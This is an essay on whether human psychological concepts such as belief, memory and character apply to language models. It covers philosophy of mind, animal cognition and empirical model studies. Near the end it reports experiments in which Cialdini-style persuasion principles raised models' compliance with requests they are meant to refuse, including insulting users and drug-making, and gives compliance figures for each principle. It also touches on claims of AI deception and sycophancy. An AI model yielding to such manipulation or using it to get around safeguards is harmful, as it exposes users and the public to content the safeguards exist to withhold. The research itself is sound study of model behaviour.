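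Without this restriction, evidence would be far too easy to get. Black ravens would support the claim that everything that is either a raven or a swan is black, which implies that swans are black. Some divisions are harmless, though, such as dividing emeralds into African ones and the rest. The two groups are alike in the relevant ways, so green emeralds from Africa are good evidence about emeralds elsewhere.

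Suppose that pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, and that researchers find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks this finding gives them no reason to expect the same of Martians, since it holds for people only because of how human brains are wired. He also argues more generally that a particular pain can cause only what the physical state that realises it can cause. Since sciences group things by what they can cause, he concludes that pains with very different physical bases belong in different groups.

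On this view, psychology divides into separate theories, such as one of human pain and one of reptile pain, each with its own physical explanation. Kim does not think this makes psychology a pseudoscience. He adds that people are probably less alike than cars of the same Chevrolet model, and that even a psychology of humans is possible only because, by luck, their bodies don't differ greatly in ways that matter to their minds.

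Fodor replied in 1997, in "Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years", that pain is defined by its role, so a creature with a new kind of brain could be in pain. He contrasted this with jade, which is just jadeite or nephrite, so that a green mineral from Mars with a different structure would not be jade. There may therefore be laws about everything that plays the role of pain, and only research can show whether there are. Fodor thought the sciences had already found many cases in which physically different things behave alike on a larger scale, though he admitted he did not know why this happens. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, also denies that psychological kinds are unfit for science just because they have many realisations.

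Physics has at least some laws of the sort Fodor needs. A weight bouncing on a spring and a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor have very little physically in common. If *x* is the weight's distance from its resting point and *q* is the charge on the capacitor, then, ignoring friction and electrical resistance,

$$m\ddot{x} = -k\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad L\,\ddot{q} = -\frac{1}{C}\,q$$

These are the same equation with different letters. Each system oscillates, taking $2\pi\sqrt{m/k}$ seconds per cycle for the spring and $2\pi\sqrt{LC}$ for the circuit. Quadrupling the mass of the weight doubles the time per cycle, and so does quadrupling the coil's inductance *L*. Someone who had only worked with springs could predict this about the circuit if they knew it obeyed an equation of this form.

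Without that knowledge, the evidence from springs would be as useless as the evidence from jadeite. Evidence from one system applies to another when the regularity follows from an organisation that both share. Some psychological regularities are like this. A person, a rat or a robot that estimates a distance by averaging *n* equally noisy, independent glimpses will typically be wrong by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each needs four times as many glimpses to halve its error. But anxiety after random pains may well depend on hormones and circuits that only some animals have. Kim seems right about the anxiety and Fodor about the glimpses, but we can't tell from either argument which kind of regularity is more common in psychology.

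### How many ways there are to realise a mind

Kim accepted for the sake of argument that mental states can have very different physical bases. Some philosophers now question this as well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability*.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that there are fewer cases of multiple realisation among minds than philosophers have supposed. On their account, two things are a case of it only if they do the same job in different ways, and a physical difference between them is not always enough. Painting a corkscrew red does not change how it pulls corks, but a corkscrew with two levers and a waiter's folding one do pull corks differently, so they are a real case.

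An experiment on ferrets shows how hard it can be to find a case of the same mental capacity realised in two different ways. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals came to see with it. But the region developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, like those in the ordinary visual part of the brain, and the ferrets saw less sharply than normal. So the tissue had partly turned into the usual kind, and it did not do quite the same job.

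The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in "Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism" (2022) that a function limits what can perform it. A chip that replaced a neuron would need to do more than pass on the same electrical pulses, because neurons also respond to many chemicals, and some release nitric oxide, a gas that seeps through membranes and affects nearby cells. A part that did all of this would have to be physically a lot like a neuron.

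If these philosophers are right, psychologists can worry less about the jade problem when they move from humans to other mammals, whose brains are built in similar ways, but should worry more when they move to machines. But Cao's argument depends on how much of what a neuron does is part of its function. Neurons have weight and give off heat, and presumably neither is part of what it is to remember a phone number. Nitric oxide might similarly affect how people learn without being part of what learning is, in which case a chip could learn without it.

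### Whether memory has to work like human memory

Philosophers have argued about this question of detail most fully for memory. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that its contents are therefore part of his mind.

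Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that human memory has features the notebook lacks. People remember words better if they came up with them than if they read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Old learning can also interfere with new learning. Someone who has learned to answer "river" to the word "table" will have more trouble learning to answer "candle" instead. Otto can look up a word just as easily whether he thought of it himself or copied it, and his old entries don't make the new ones harder to read. Rupert concluded that notebooks and human memory are different kinds of thing, and that a category broad enough to include both would explain very little.

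Clark replied that this test would also deny memory to a Martian whose brain stored information without these effects. Mark Sprevak made a similar argument in 2009. If a Martian's brain kept its records as ink marks, we would still say that the Martian remembered things, so it seems unfair to exclude Otto because his ink is outside his head. But Sprevak thought the argument counted against functionalism, because a version broad enough to include Martians would make far too many objects around us part of our minds.

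A language model's context is rather like Otto's notebook. It is the text the model can draw on when it writes the next word, including the conversation so far and any documents or notes that the user or the surrounding program has added. A user might supply twenty pairs of words, ask the assistant to make up twenty more, and later test it on all forty.

Rupert's test concerns what the whole system recalls, so looking at the stored text, which contains all the pairs in full, can't settle whether a model shows the generation effect. A model may use some parts of its context more than others, and it would take an experiment to find out whether it recalls its own pairs better. A positive result would still be hard to interpret, because a model that learned from human writing could be playing a person who remembers their own words best, just as it could play a forgetful old man while the answer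 was in its context. It could pass the test this way even if its memory worked nothing like ours.

The context passes the Martian test more easily. A Martian would surely count as remembering a conversation if a scroll in its head recorded everything it heard and said, and it consulted the scroll before each word. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, however, say that language models by themselves can't form memories. They think a model needs a file like those of the inhabitants of Smallville, and they take a sentence in an inhabitant's file to be the best candidate for one of its beliefs.

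These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Without such a file, nothing from the context carries over to the next conversation, but a model can still have remembered information that it later loses. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, could still keep a number in mind by repeating it, and psychologists call this short-term memory. That term doesn't quite fit the context either, because human short-term memory holds only a few items, while a model's context can hold a whole book word for word.

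Rupert and Clark could agree on all these facts about the context. Someone who wants psychology to stop at humans and animals can still call the context memory, in the broad sense of keeping information for later use, without assuming that the laws of human recall apply to it. Someone who wants a general science can accept that the generation effect may be found only in certain creatures and their imitators. Both then have to test different systems to find out how widely each term applies, as Shevlin's distinction between shallow and deep concepts also suggests. Learning how widely "memory" applies will not settle how widely "fear" does, and "memory" itself may need several answers.

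## The view that human psychological concepts misdescribe language models

Tests of how widely concepts like "memory" or "fear" apply are useful only if researchers can interpret the results fairly, and some doubt that they can with chatbots. People readily see minds in things, and a system that learned to talk by predicting text may talk like a person for reasons quite unlike a person's. On this view, words such as "believes" and "wants" can misdescribe a language model even when they seem to fit.

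### Minds supplied by the observer

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each message for key words and turned the user's sentence into a reply. If a user typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. The program contained no information about unhappiness, yet people credited it with understanding them. Peters (2026) recounts in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that Weizenbaum called this "powerful delusional thinking".

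In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people are polite even to computers. After a lesson given by a computer, participants rated its teaching more highly when they answered questions about it on the same computer than on a different one. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) write in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that experts can be subject to such effects too.

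In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without AI expertise to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The average was 4.68 for a group of items such as remembering things and making choices, 2.63 for a group that included feeling embarrassed and holding beliefs, and 1.66 for a group that included having desires and intentions as well as getting hungry. The last group is an odd combination because the researchers took the grouping from an earlier study.

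Some participants first watched a video of less than five minutes. A video that presented language models as companions raised the average over all 40 items to 3.37, from 2.89 among people who saw no video. The average was 2.80 among people who saw a video explaining next-word prediction, which was not reliably different from the no-video group. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below infants and animals, though not robots, for experience. Describing ChatGPT in humanlike or computational terms in a news story did not change the ratings, so how easily people's opinions shift may depend on what they are shown.

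These people weren't projecting a whole human mind onto the machine. It is also unclear how many of them meant what they said. Peters lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious, including commercial pretence, loyalty to an online community, make-believe and delusion. Conversely, someone may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

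People's readiness to see minds does not show that any particular attribution is false. Although people sometimes see faces in clouds, most of the faces they see are real. This readiness is a good reason to distrust a casual impression of a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to distrust a result like Smolin and Wilder's, where a single degree of belief predicted answers that the researchers had held back.

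Too much caution also leads to errors. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's face and posture. Partly in reaction to such cases, behaviourists banned talk of animals' thoughts, and for decades scientists missed abilities they would have found by looking. When Jane Goodall reported in 1960 that chimpanzees fished for termites with sticks, many scientists dismissed her as sentimental.

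Some critics of AI testing adopt a similar ban. According to Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, their rule is that passing a behavioural test is no evidence that an AI system has a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world. He argues that this rule has an absurd consequence, which some invented numbers can illustrate.

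Suppose that a system can understand language only if it has a special feature *F*. We give *F* a probability of 0.2 and think that half the systems with *F* understand, so the probability of understanding is 0.1. Among systems with *F*, passing the test raises the probability of understanding to 0.8. But the rule tells us that, while we don't know whether a system has *F*, passing must leave the probability of understanding at 0.1. So

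$$0.1 = 0.8 \times \Pr(F \mid \text{pass}), \qquad \Pr(F \mid \text{pass}) = 0.125$$

Passing the test has made it less likely that the system has *F*, the feature that understanding requires, and failing would make it more likely. A critic can avoid this consequence by being certain that language models lack *F*, because then no test result matters. But the critic needs an argument about *F* and about language models to justify that certainty, and can't get one from the human habit of seeing minds everywhere.

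### Similar behaviour from different causes

In *Toward a Science of Other Minds*, Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone (2000) think that what they call the argument by analogy fails for thoughts about what others think, know or want. For example, a girl hides the biscuits because she thinks her brother will eat them if he knows where they are, so when a chimpanzee hides food from a rival, we naturally assume that it has a similar thought. The argument depends on the assumptions that we can tell by introspection which mental states cause our behaviour, and that similar behaviour in another species has similar causes.

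They suggest that the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees already deceived each other, bore grudges and reconciled, without any idea that others had minds. Humans later evolved the ability to think about mental states and began to explain these old behaviours in terms of them. Chimpanzees may therefore behave much as we do without having the thoughts we would have, and we may often act without those thoughts too. The girl might have hidden the biscuits without considering what her brother would think, and worked that out only when somebody asked her why.

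Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, used this idea to criticise a well-known experiment. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food between them. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not watched. The subordinate seemed to know what its rival knew, but it could have followed a rule about behaviour alone, such as to avoid food if the dominant was present and facing it. The explanation in terms of knowledge is no simpler, because to work out what the dominant knew, the subordinate would first have to notice where the dominant was and which way it was facing, and that would already be enough to follow the rule.

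More controls of the same kind would not help, so Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different test. A chimpanzee first tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in total darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then begs for food from two people, one wearing the red bucket and the other wearing the blue. She has never seen anyone else wear these buckets, so she has had no chance to learn how people behave in them. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing.

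In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a test along these lines. Great apes learned from their own experience whether a barrier was opaque or see-through, and their eye movements suggested that they expected a person behind an opaque barrier to act on an outdated belief. Many comparative psychologists had already concluded from positive results in earlier experiments that animals attribute some mental states to others, as Halina describes in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, though sceptics remained.

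Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* recommends the same scrutiny for claims that AI systems deceive people. The case against analogy is in one way stronger for language models than for chimpanzees. Defenders of the chimpanzee analogy can appeal to a recent common ancestor, though Povinelli and Vonk point out that some bats navigate by echo while their closest relatives do not. A language model shares no ancestor with us and has only our text, from which it could have learned how lies usually go without keeping track of what anyone knows. Even the dishonest car dealer, who misleads each customer about a different fact, might be following a rule to answer each customer's question falsely.

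However, this argument does not challenge most of intuitive psychology. According to Povinelli and Vonk, everyone agrees that chimpanzees have mental representations, and the dispute is only about whether these include representations of other minds. A chimpanzee can want the food and remember where it is without thinking about what its rival knows. Similarly, an assistant might have beliefs about a faulty program but none about what its user believes.

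The argument also shows only that similar behaviour can have different causes, so researchers still have to find out whether it does in language models. The bucket test suggests one way to do this. Suppose files with a certain made-up label always open as blank pages for an assistant. The assistant then has to leave instructions for a second assistant, either in a file with that label or in an ordinary one. If it avoids the label without any hint that the second assistant will also see blank pages, it has probably used its own experience to predict what another system will see, since no text in its training could have told it about the label.

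### Predicting people without being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) that the training task should make us doubt that models think like people, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can make up a few nonsense words, but predicting which ones a particular stranger will make up would take extraordinary insight into that stranger. Likewise, a scientist can write a paper's results section by copying down what happened in the laboratory, while a system that predicts this text has to foresee the result.

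A model in training has to infer from a few lines which of millions of people might be writing and predict what each of them would write next, while a writer only has to be one person. Yudkowsky concluded that the model's task is different from being human and harder, and that it would be surprising if a system that learned to do it thought as humans do.

Critics often compare a language model to an actress. To play a drunk well, she needs to be sober, because the part takes precise control over her speech and balance. We can predict her next line by thinking about how drunk people behave, but if somebody shouts "Fire!" in the theatre, we should think about the actress instead. Similarly, intuitive psychology might predict an assistant's ordinary conversation but fail when it matters most, because it describes the character and tells us nothing about the model playing it.

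Those who think that post-training selects a persona accept much of this, since they too distinguish the network from the Assistant. The two sides disagree about whether the network is like an actress, with aims of her own that could take over from the character's. A human actress has such aims because she has a life outside the theatre. Pre-training gives a network no such life. Yudkowsky argues that the network probably doesn't think like us, but that would not mean it wants anything. Reinforcement learning might give it aims of its own, since it rewards results regardless of which character achieves them.

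Assistants' odd behaviour in strange situations can still make sense as that of some character, like Claude Opus 4's professed goal of making paperclips. We should expect this if there is only a character, but it is weak evidence against there being an actress behind the character, because a good actress also stays in character when something unexpected happens on stage.

Other critics draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training task. They say that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" and that such a simple task cannot produce thought. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that by this reasoning humans are "just next-child producers". Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, which is also a simple standard, yet it produced a brain that can do algebra. Hussain and colleagues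 add that some respected theories treat prediction as the brain's basic job, and that most current models have also had training that rewards things other than prediction.

Hussain and colleagues admit that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than a collection of text, and they don't claim to have shown that language models think. Their comparison shows that a simple goal can produce a complicated system, but it gives no reason to expect a humanlike one, and Yudkowsky could use it himself. They expect humanlike aims for the reason the inheritance view gives, which is that a system predicts human text better if it models the writers' purposes. Yudkowsky can answer that a system can model a purpose without having it.

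Hussain and colleagues also consider the objection that a language model is "just a machine". If thought is human by definition, then machines can't think, but neither can chimpanzees, and we have learned a great deal by studying chimpanzees as though they could. A more moderate version of the objection is that we should require very strong evidence that a machine thinks, because people so easily see minds in machines. Hussain and colleagues answer that people are also inclined to think their own minds are special. For example, people often rely on a human adviser rather than an algorithm that does equally well or better.

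### Whether a model's words mean anything

Most evidence about an assistant's beliefs comes from what it writes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that these outputs have no literal meaning. If this is right, an assistant that types "the file is missing" has not made a claim, so it can't have lied or been mistaken.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with a human speaker, Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most of us would say that her statement was false, although it would have been true if she had meant a cricket bat. So her intention helped to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds for all language, because any string of letters could mean anything, and it takes a speaker's intentions and beliefs to connect it with one set of conventions.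 These attitudes need not be conscious. Sita intends to talk about the animal if a thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such attitudes. It receives numbers that stand for tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. Training then teaches the model which tokens tend to follow which. Networks of this type can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that such a network cannot know whether its numbers encode language or the brain activity of a fish.

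One reply is that speakers can inherit a word's meaning from the people they got it from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a result that Gödel proved. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. She can refer to him even though her only belief about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Language models get their words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that names also depend on speakers' intentions. They use Saul Kripke's example, in which someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor.

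Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack such intentions is weaker. "Bat" has the same number in every sentence only when it enters the network. Later layers take account of context, so they represent "bat" differently after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. If a representation of the animal leads an assistant to suggest calling a wildlife rescue service, it comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. The fish doesn't seem to be a serious problem either. Brain cells also receive pulses that carry no label, and the ferrets still learned to see with tissue meant for hearing.

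Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from what models write. An interpretationist could also judge an assistant by its actions, such as repairing a program, and ignore the meaning of its words.

### Errors that come from the training task

Tests designed for humans may miss the ways in which language models differ from us. In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed predicting a system's errors from the problem it learned to solve. A system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

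They tested this with ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Decoding is mechanical, so someone who can decode one sentence can decode any other. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online, than with rarer shifts.

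These figures are now out of date. The same researchers later tested o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, but it was still more accurate and needed less reasoning when the answer was likely. Assistants that can run programs can avoid the difficulty more easily, since a few lines of code will decode any message, however strange.

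The cipher results are a problem for anyone who predicts a model's behaviour from the belief that it "knows how to decode". That belief would be enough to predict what a person would do, but with GPT-4 one also had to know that it leaned towards likely text. People have comparable weaknesses, though. They are slow to name the ink colour when the word "green" is printed in red, because reading interferes, but nobody concludes from this that they can't see red. GPT-4 might similarly have had a method for decoding that its habit of writing likely text often disrupted.

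The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf think that researchers often overlook this kind of possibility because they judge models by human standards. A model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. If we ask it whether "the keys is on the table" is grammatical, it has to understand a question about grammar as well as know the grammar. We can avoid this extra demand by comparing the probabilities it gives to that sentence and to "the keys are on the table", and models have often done better on such comparisons.

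Animal researchers have made the same mistake. As Asterisk recounts, gibbons ignored tools that experimenters laid on the ground and so seemed less clever than other apes. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things up from a flat surface. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them at once. Similarly, early language models did better on word problems when the user added "Let's think step by step", which led them to write out the intermediate steps.

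Millière and Rathkopf also object when people dismiss a model's success because it used a method that no human would. The small network that learned to add on a clock face turns numbers into waves and combines them with trigonometry. No child adds hours this way, but the method gives correct answers to sums that were not in its training data, so it seems unfair to deny that the network can add. This defence works best for abilities that we define by their results, and it would not show that a model was afraid.

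People can excuse any failure by suggesting that the model had the ability but something else got in the way. That suggestion is worth little until someone removes the supposed obstacle and tests the model again, as the experimenters did with the gibbons.

### Human assumptions in AI research

Ibrahim and Cheng argue that human concepts also limit what researchers think of trying. To measure how common such concepts are, they took abstracts of papers on language technology, hid the word for the system in each relevant sentence, and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

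$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

If *A* is above zero, the sentence describes the system more like a person than a thing. The share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. For computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, the percentages in the study's text are much higher than those in its graph, though both show a rise. *A* measures wording, and a researcher who writes that a model "refuses" may only be saving space.

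They are more concerned about assumptions that remain even when the wording is careful. Because people often reason in words, developers have had models reason in words too, although a model can also feed its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into text. Calling a model's excessive agreement "sycophancy" may lead people to treat it like a character flaw and write prompts that encourage independence. Calling a false statement "deception" suggests that the model intended to deceive, when it might be more useful to look at the training data and at what reinforcement rewarded.

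Ibrahim and Cheng credit human concepts with advances in research, including step-by-step reasoning, and don't want researchers to give them up. They accept that some human framing may be inevitable for systems trained on human text. They acknowledge that one of the new metaphors they recommend, Shanahan's role play, still uses the terms of folk psychology.

Psychological terms can also help researchers find possible causes in a model's training. For example, inoculation prompting is a much more obvious idea to someone who asks what writing insecure code would suggest about a person's character than to someone who thinks of training only as strengthening certain outputs.

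## How well intuitive psychology predicts what models do

Almost anyone can think of a belief or character trait that would explain what a model has already done. That explanation is worth more if it also predicts the model's behaviour in new cases, and does so better than a method that uses no psychology.

The comparison is needed because crude methods often do well. Suppose an assistant recommends a blood test for 90 patients in every 100. Someone who studies its opinion of each patient and predicts its advice correctly 92 times in 100 has hardly beaten a colleague who always guesses "test". Statisticians often measure the improvement with

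$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (a - \hat a)^2}{\sum (a - \bar a)^2}$$

where *a* is the actual answer, *â* the predicted one and *ā* the average. A value of 0 means that the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that they are perfect.

The average is a weak baseline, and Sohail and colleagues used stronger ones to analyse how 67 people played the employee in their game of working and shirking. They fitted four accounts of the players' choices. In the first, the player works or shirks with fixed probabilities. In the second, the player repeats whatever has been rewarded, without forming beliefs about the employer. In the third, the player forms expectations from the employer's past choices, and in the fourth, the player also expects the employer to react to what the player does. The fourth account, which attributes the most beliefs to the player, fitted the human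 players best. Sohail and colleagues also found signs of such reasoning in language models, though these signs differed markedly between providers and model sizes.

### Predicting decisions from a degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder have run the most thorough test of belief. For each kidney patient, each werewolf suspect and each social science experiment, they asked a model for one numerical probability, two rougher estimates and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. One decision was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve came with terms, which the prompts stated in three ways:

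- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent;
- screen or don't, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person;
- accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not.

Anyone who only wants the best result on average should give the same answer to all three. If *z* is their degree of belief that the patient is ill, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth *zr* − (1 − *z*) on average, which is positive when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). For a bet that wins four points, this threshold is 20 per cent. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

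For their hardest tests they put the threshold, *τ*, into the equation that links belief to choice:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\,\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)\,]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's degree of belief is 0.30, *α* is 0 and *β* is 3. At a threshold of 20 per cent, logit(0.30) is −0.85 and logit(0.20) is −1.39, a difference of 0.54. Multiplying by *β* gives 1.62, which corresponds to an 83 per cent chance of a yes. At a threshold of 33.3 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent. If *β* is 20, the two chances are over 99 per cent and about 4 per cent, so the model says yes almost exactly when its belief exceeds the threshold. Among the nine models that Smolin and Wilder tested, the stronger ones came closer to this second pattern. The weaker ones were also more likely to say yes when their inferred belief was higher, but the relationship was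 noisy.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the equation's constants from one set of cases and predicted the answers in another. For the most capable models, *R*² was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. They then fitted the equation only to terms stated as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict answers when the terms were stated as bets. They also fitted it to two subjects and predicted the third, and finally left out both a subject and a way of stating the terms. For the best models, the predictions still put the answers in almost perfect order, with an *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, they became much less accurate.

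This is hard to explain as curve-fitting, since a formula that merely summarised past advice about kidneys couldn't predict advice about werewolves. But a statistician could predict a sensible model's decision without supposing that the model believes anything, by estimating each patient's risk from age, blood pressure and diabetes and comparing it with the threshold. This is a more serious rival explanation, and an *R*² that compares predictions with the average doesn't rule it out.

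In another experiment, which better answers the statistician, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times and answer questions after each round. The statistician would have to make the same prediction every time, because the patient is the same. Yet about half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a single case depended on which round of reasoning came before. A model's answers were also generally a better guide to its decisions when both followed the same reasoning. So attributing a belief to one run of a model can capture something that isn't in the facts of the case.

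For the best models, the probability stated in answer to a single question gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were a poorer guide, partly because these models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision under an equivalent threshold. People have similar inconsistencies, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs.

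None of this measures what the model wants, because in twelve of the thirteen decisions the prompt told the model what to care about. Only the plain decision leaves that to the model. If the model recommended screening for anyone with a risk above 8 per cent, it would be acting as though a missed case were 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary test. That would begin to measure what it wants, but researchers would still have to show that the same preference predicts its choices in other situations.

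Emotion is even further from what Smolin and Wilder tested. A frightened person becomes more cautious about many things at once, so fear should appear as a second hidden number that affects many decisions together. They found no need for a second number, but their prompts were unlikely to frighten anyone.

### Whether persuasion works on models as it does on people

Everyday psychology also includes expectations about what will sway people. The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles of persuasion. For example, people defer to authority, do more for someone they feel united with, and are more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested these principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using requests it is supposed to refuse. The model complied 72.0 per cent of the time when the prompt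 used one of the principles, and 33.3 per cent when a matched prompt did not. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025), compliance rose from 28.1 to 67.4 per cent for requests to insult the user and from 38.5 to 76.5 per cent for requests about a drug.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about making regulated drugs, the persuasion principles raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

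| Principle | Compliance without it (%) | Compliance with it (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 |

Each principle raised compliance in all three models, each from a different company, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. So human psychology correctly predicted the direction of every effect.

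Intuitive psychology predicted the size of the effects much less well. Even with the matched prompts, which used none of the principles, compliance ranged from 19 to 57 per cent, a spread of 38 points and more than any principle added. Predicting how often a model will comply therefore requires knowing exactly how the request was phrased. Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects depended heavily on wording and do not rank the principles.

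The largest effect, from commitment, also has a rival explanation. In that test, the model first complied with a milder request, so the conversation already contained a compliant answer when the real request came. A system that continues text in the same style would tend to comply again, whether or not it resembles a person who wants to be consistent. This explanation works less well for unity or authority, where the difference is who is asking.

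The newer models sometimes recognised the attempt to persuade them. One wrote in its private reasoning that the user was trying to win it over with flattery. People are also harder to persuade once they recognise the technique, which may partly explain why the effect was smaller than in the older study. However, the older study also used an easier request and a weaker model.

### Whether a model's account of its character predicts its conduct

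We often learn about people's characters by asking them. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models two standard self-report questionnaires. One measures five broad traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other measures self-regulation, roughly the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than base models, and their answers varied less. Their traits also correlated much as they do in humans. For example, models that scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on self-regulation.

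Han and colleagues then gave twelve post-trained models tasks that psychologists use with people. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them. In another, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer to agree with the user. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

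Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent ran in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. The direction was as expected in 64 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3's result was clearly better than chance.

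The figures for single models come from a rather hard test. Psychologists usually compare different people, who can differ greatly in agreeableness. Han and colleagues ran each model many times under slightly different conditions and checked whether its self-ratings and its conduct varied together. This is a bit like checking whether someone who rates herself slightly more agreeable on Tuesday than on Monday also gives in more on Tuesday. If a model's character hardly changes from run to run, there is little variation for the questionnaire to measure.

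Their last experiment avoids this problem. When they instructed the models to be agreeable, the self-ratings rose steeply, but the models did not reliably give in to the user's opinion more often. Instructions to be self-controlled also changed how the models described themselves, but had no reliable effect on how many cards they turned over. The change in self-description was large, so if it had reflected a change in character, the models' behavior in the tasks should have changed too.

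These results seem to conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder, who found that what a capable model reports is an excellent guide to what it does, but the reports were about different things. A model can use the same patient file in the same way to estimate the probability of kidney disease and to decide whether to screen for it. When a model rates its own agreeableness, it may draw mainly on how assistants describe themselves, which may be unrelated to what it does when a user disagrees. The studies also tested different models. Han and colleagues included none that reason before answering, and in both studies reports matched behavior better in more capable models. It would be worth giving the questionnaires to the models that did best on Smolin and Wilder's test.

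### Mistakes that no person would make

A language model with advanced mathematical skills may still rank 9.11 above 9.9. Someone who sees this mistake may wrongly conclude that the model can't do harder mathematics. The same conclusion about a person would usually be right, because people who can't compare decimals can rarely do harder mathematics. Similarly, someone who has watched a model solve a hard problem may wrongly assume that it can handle an easy one.

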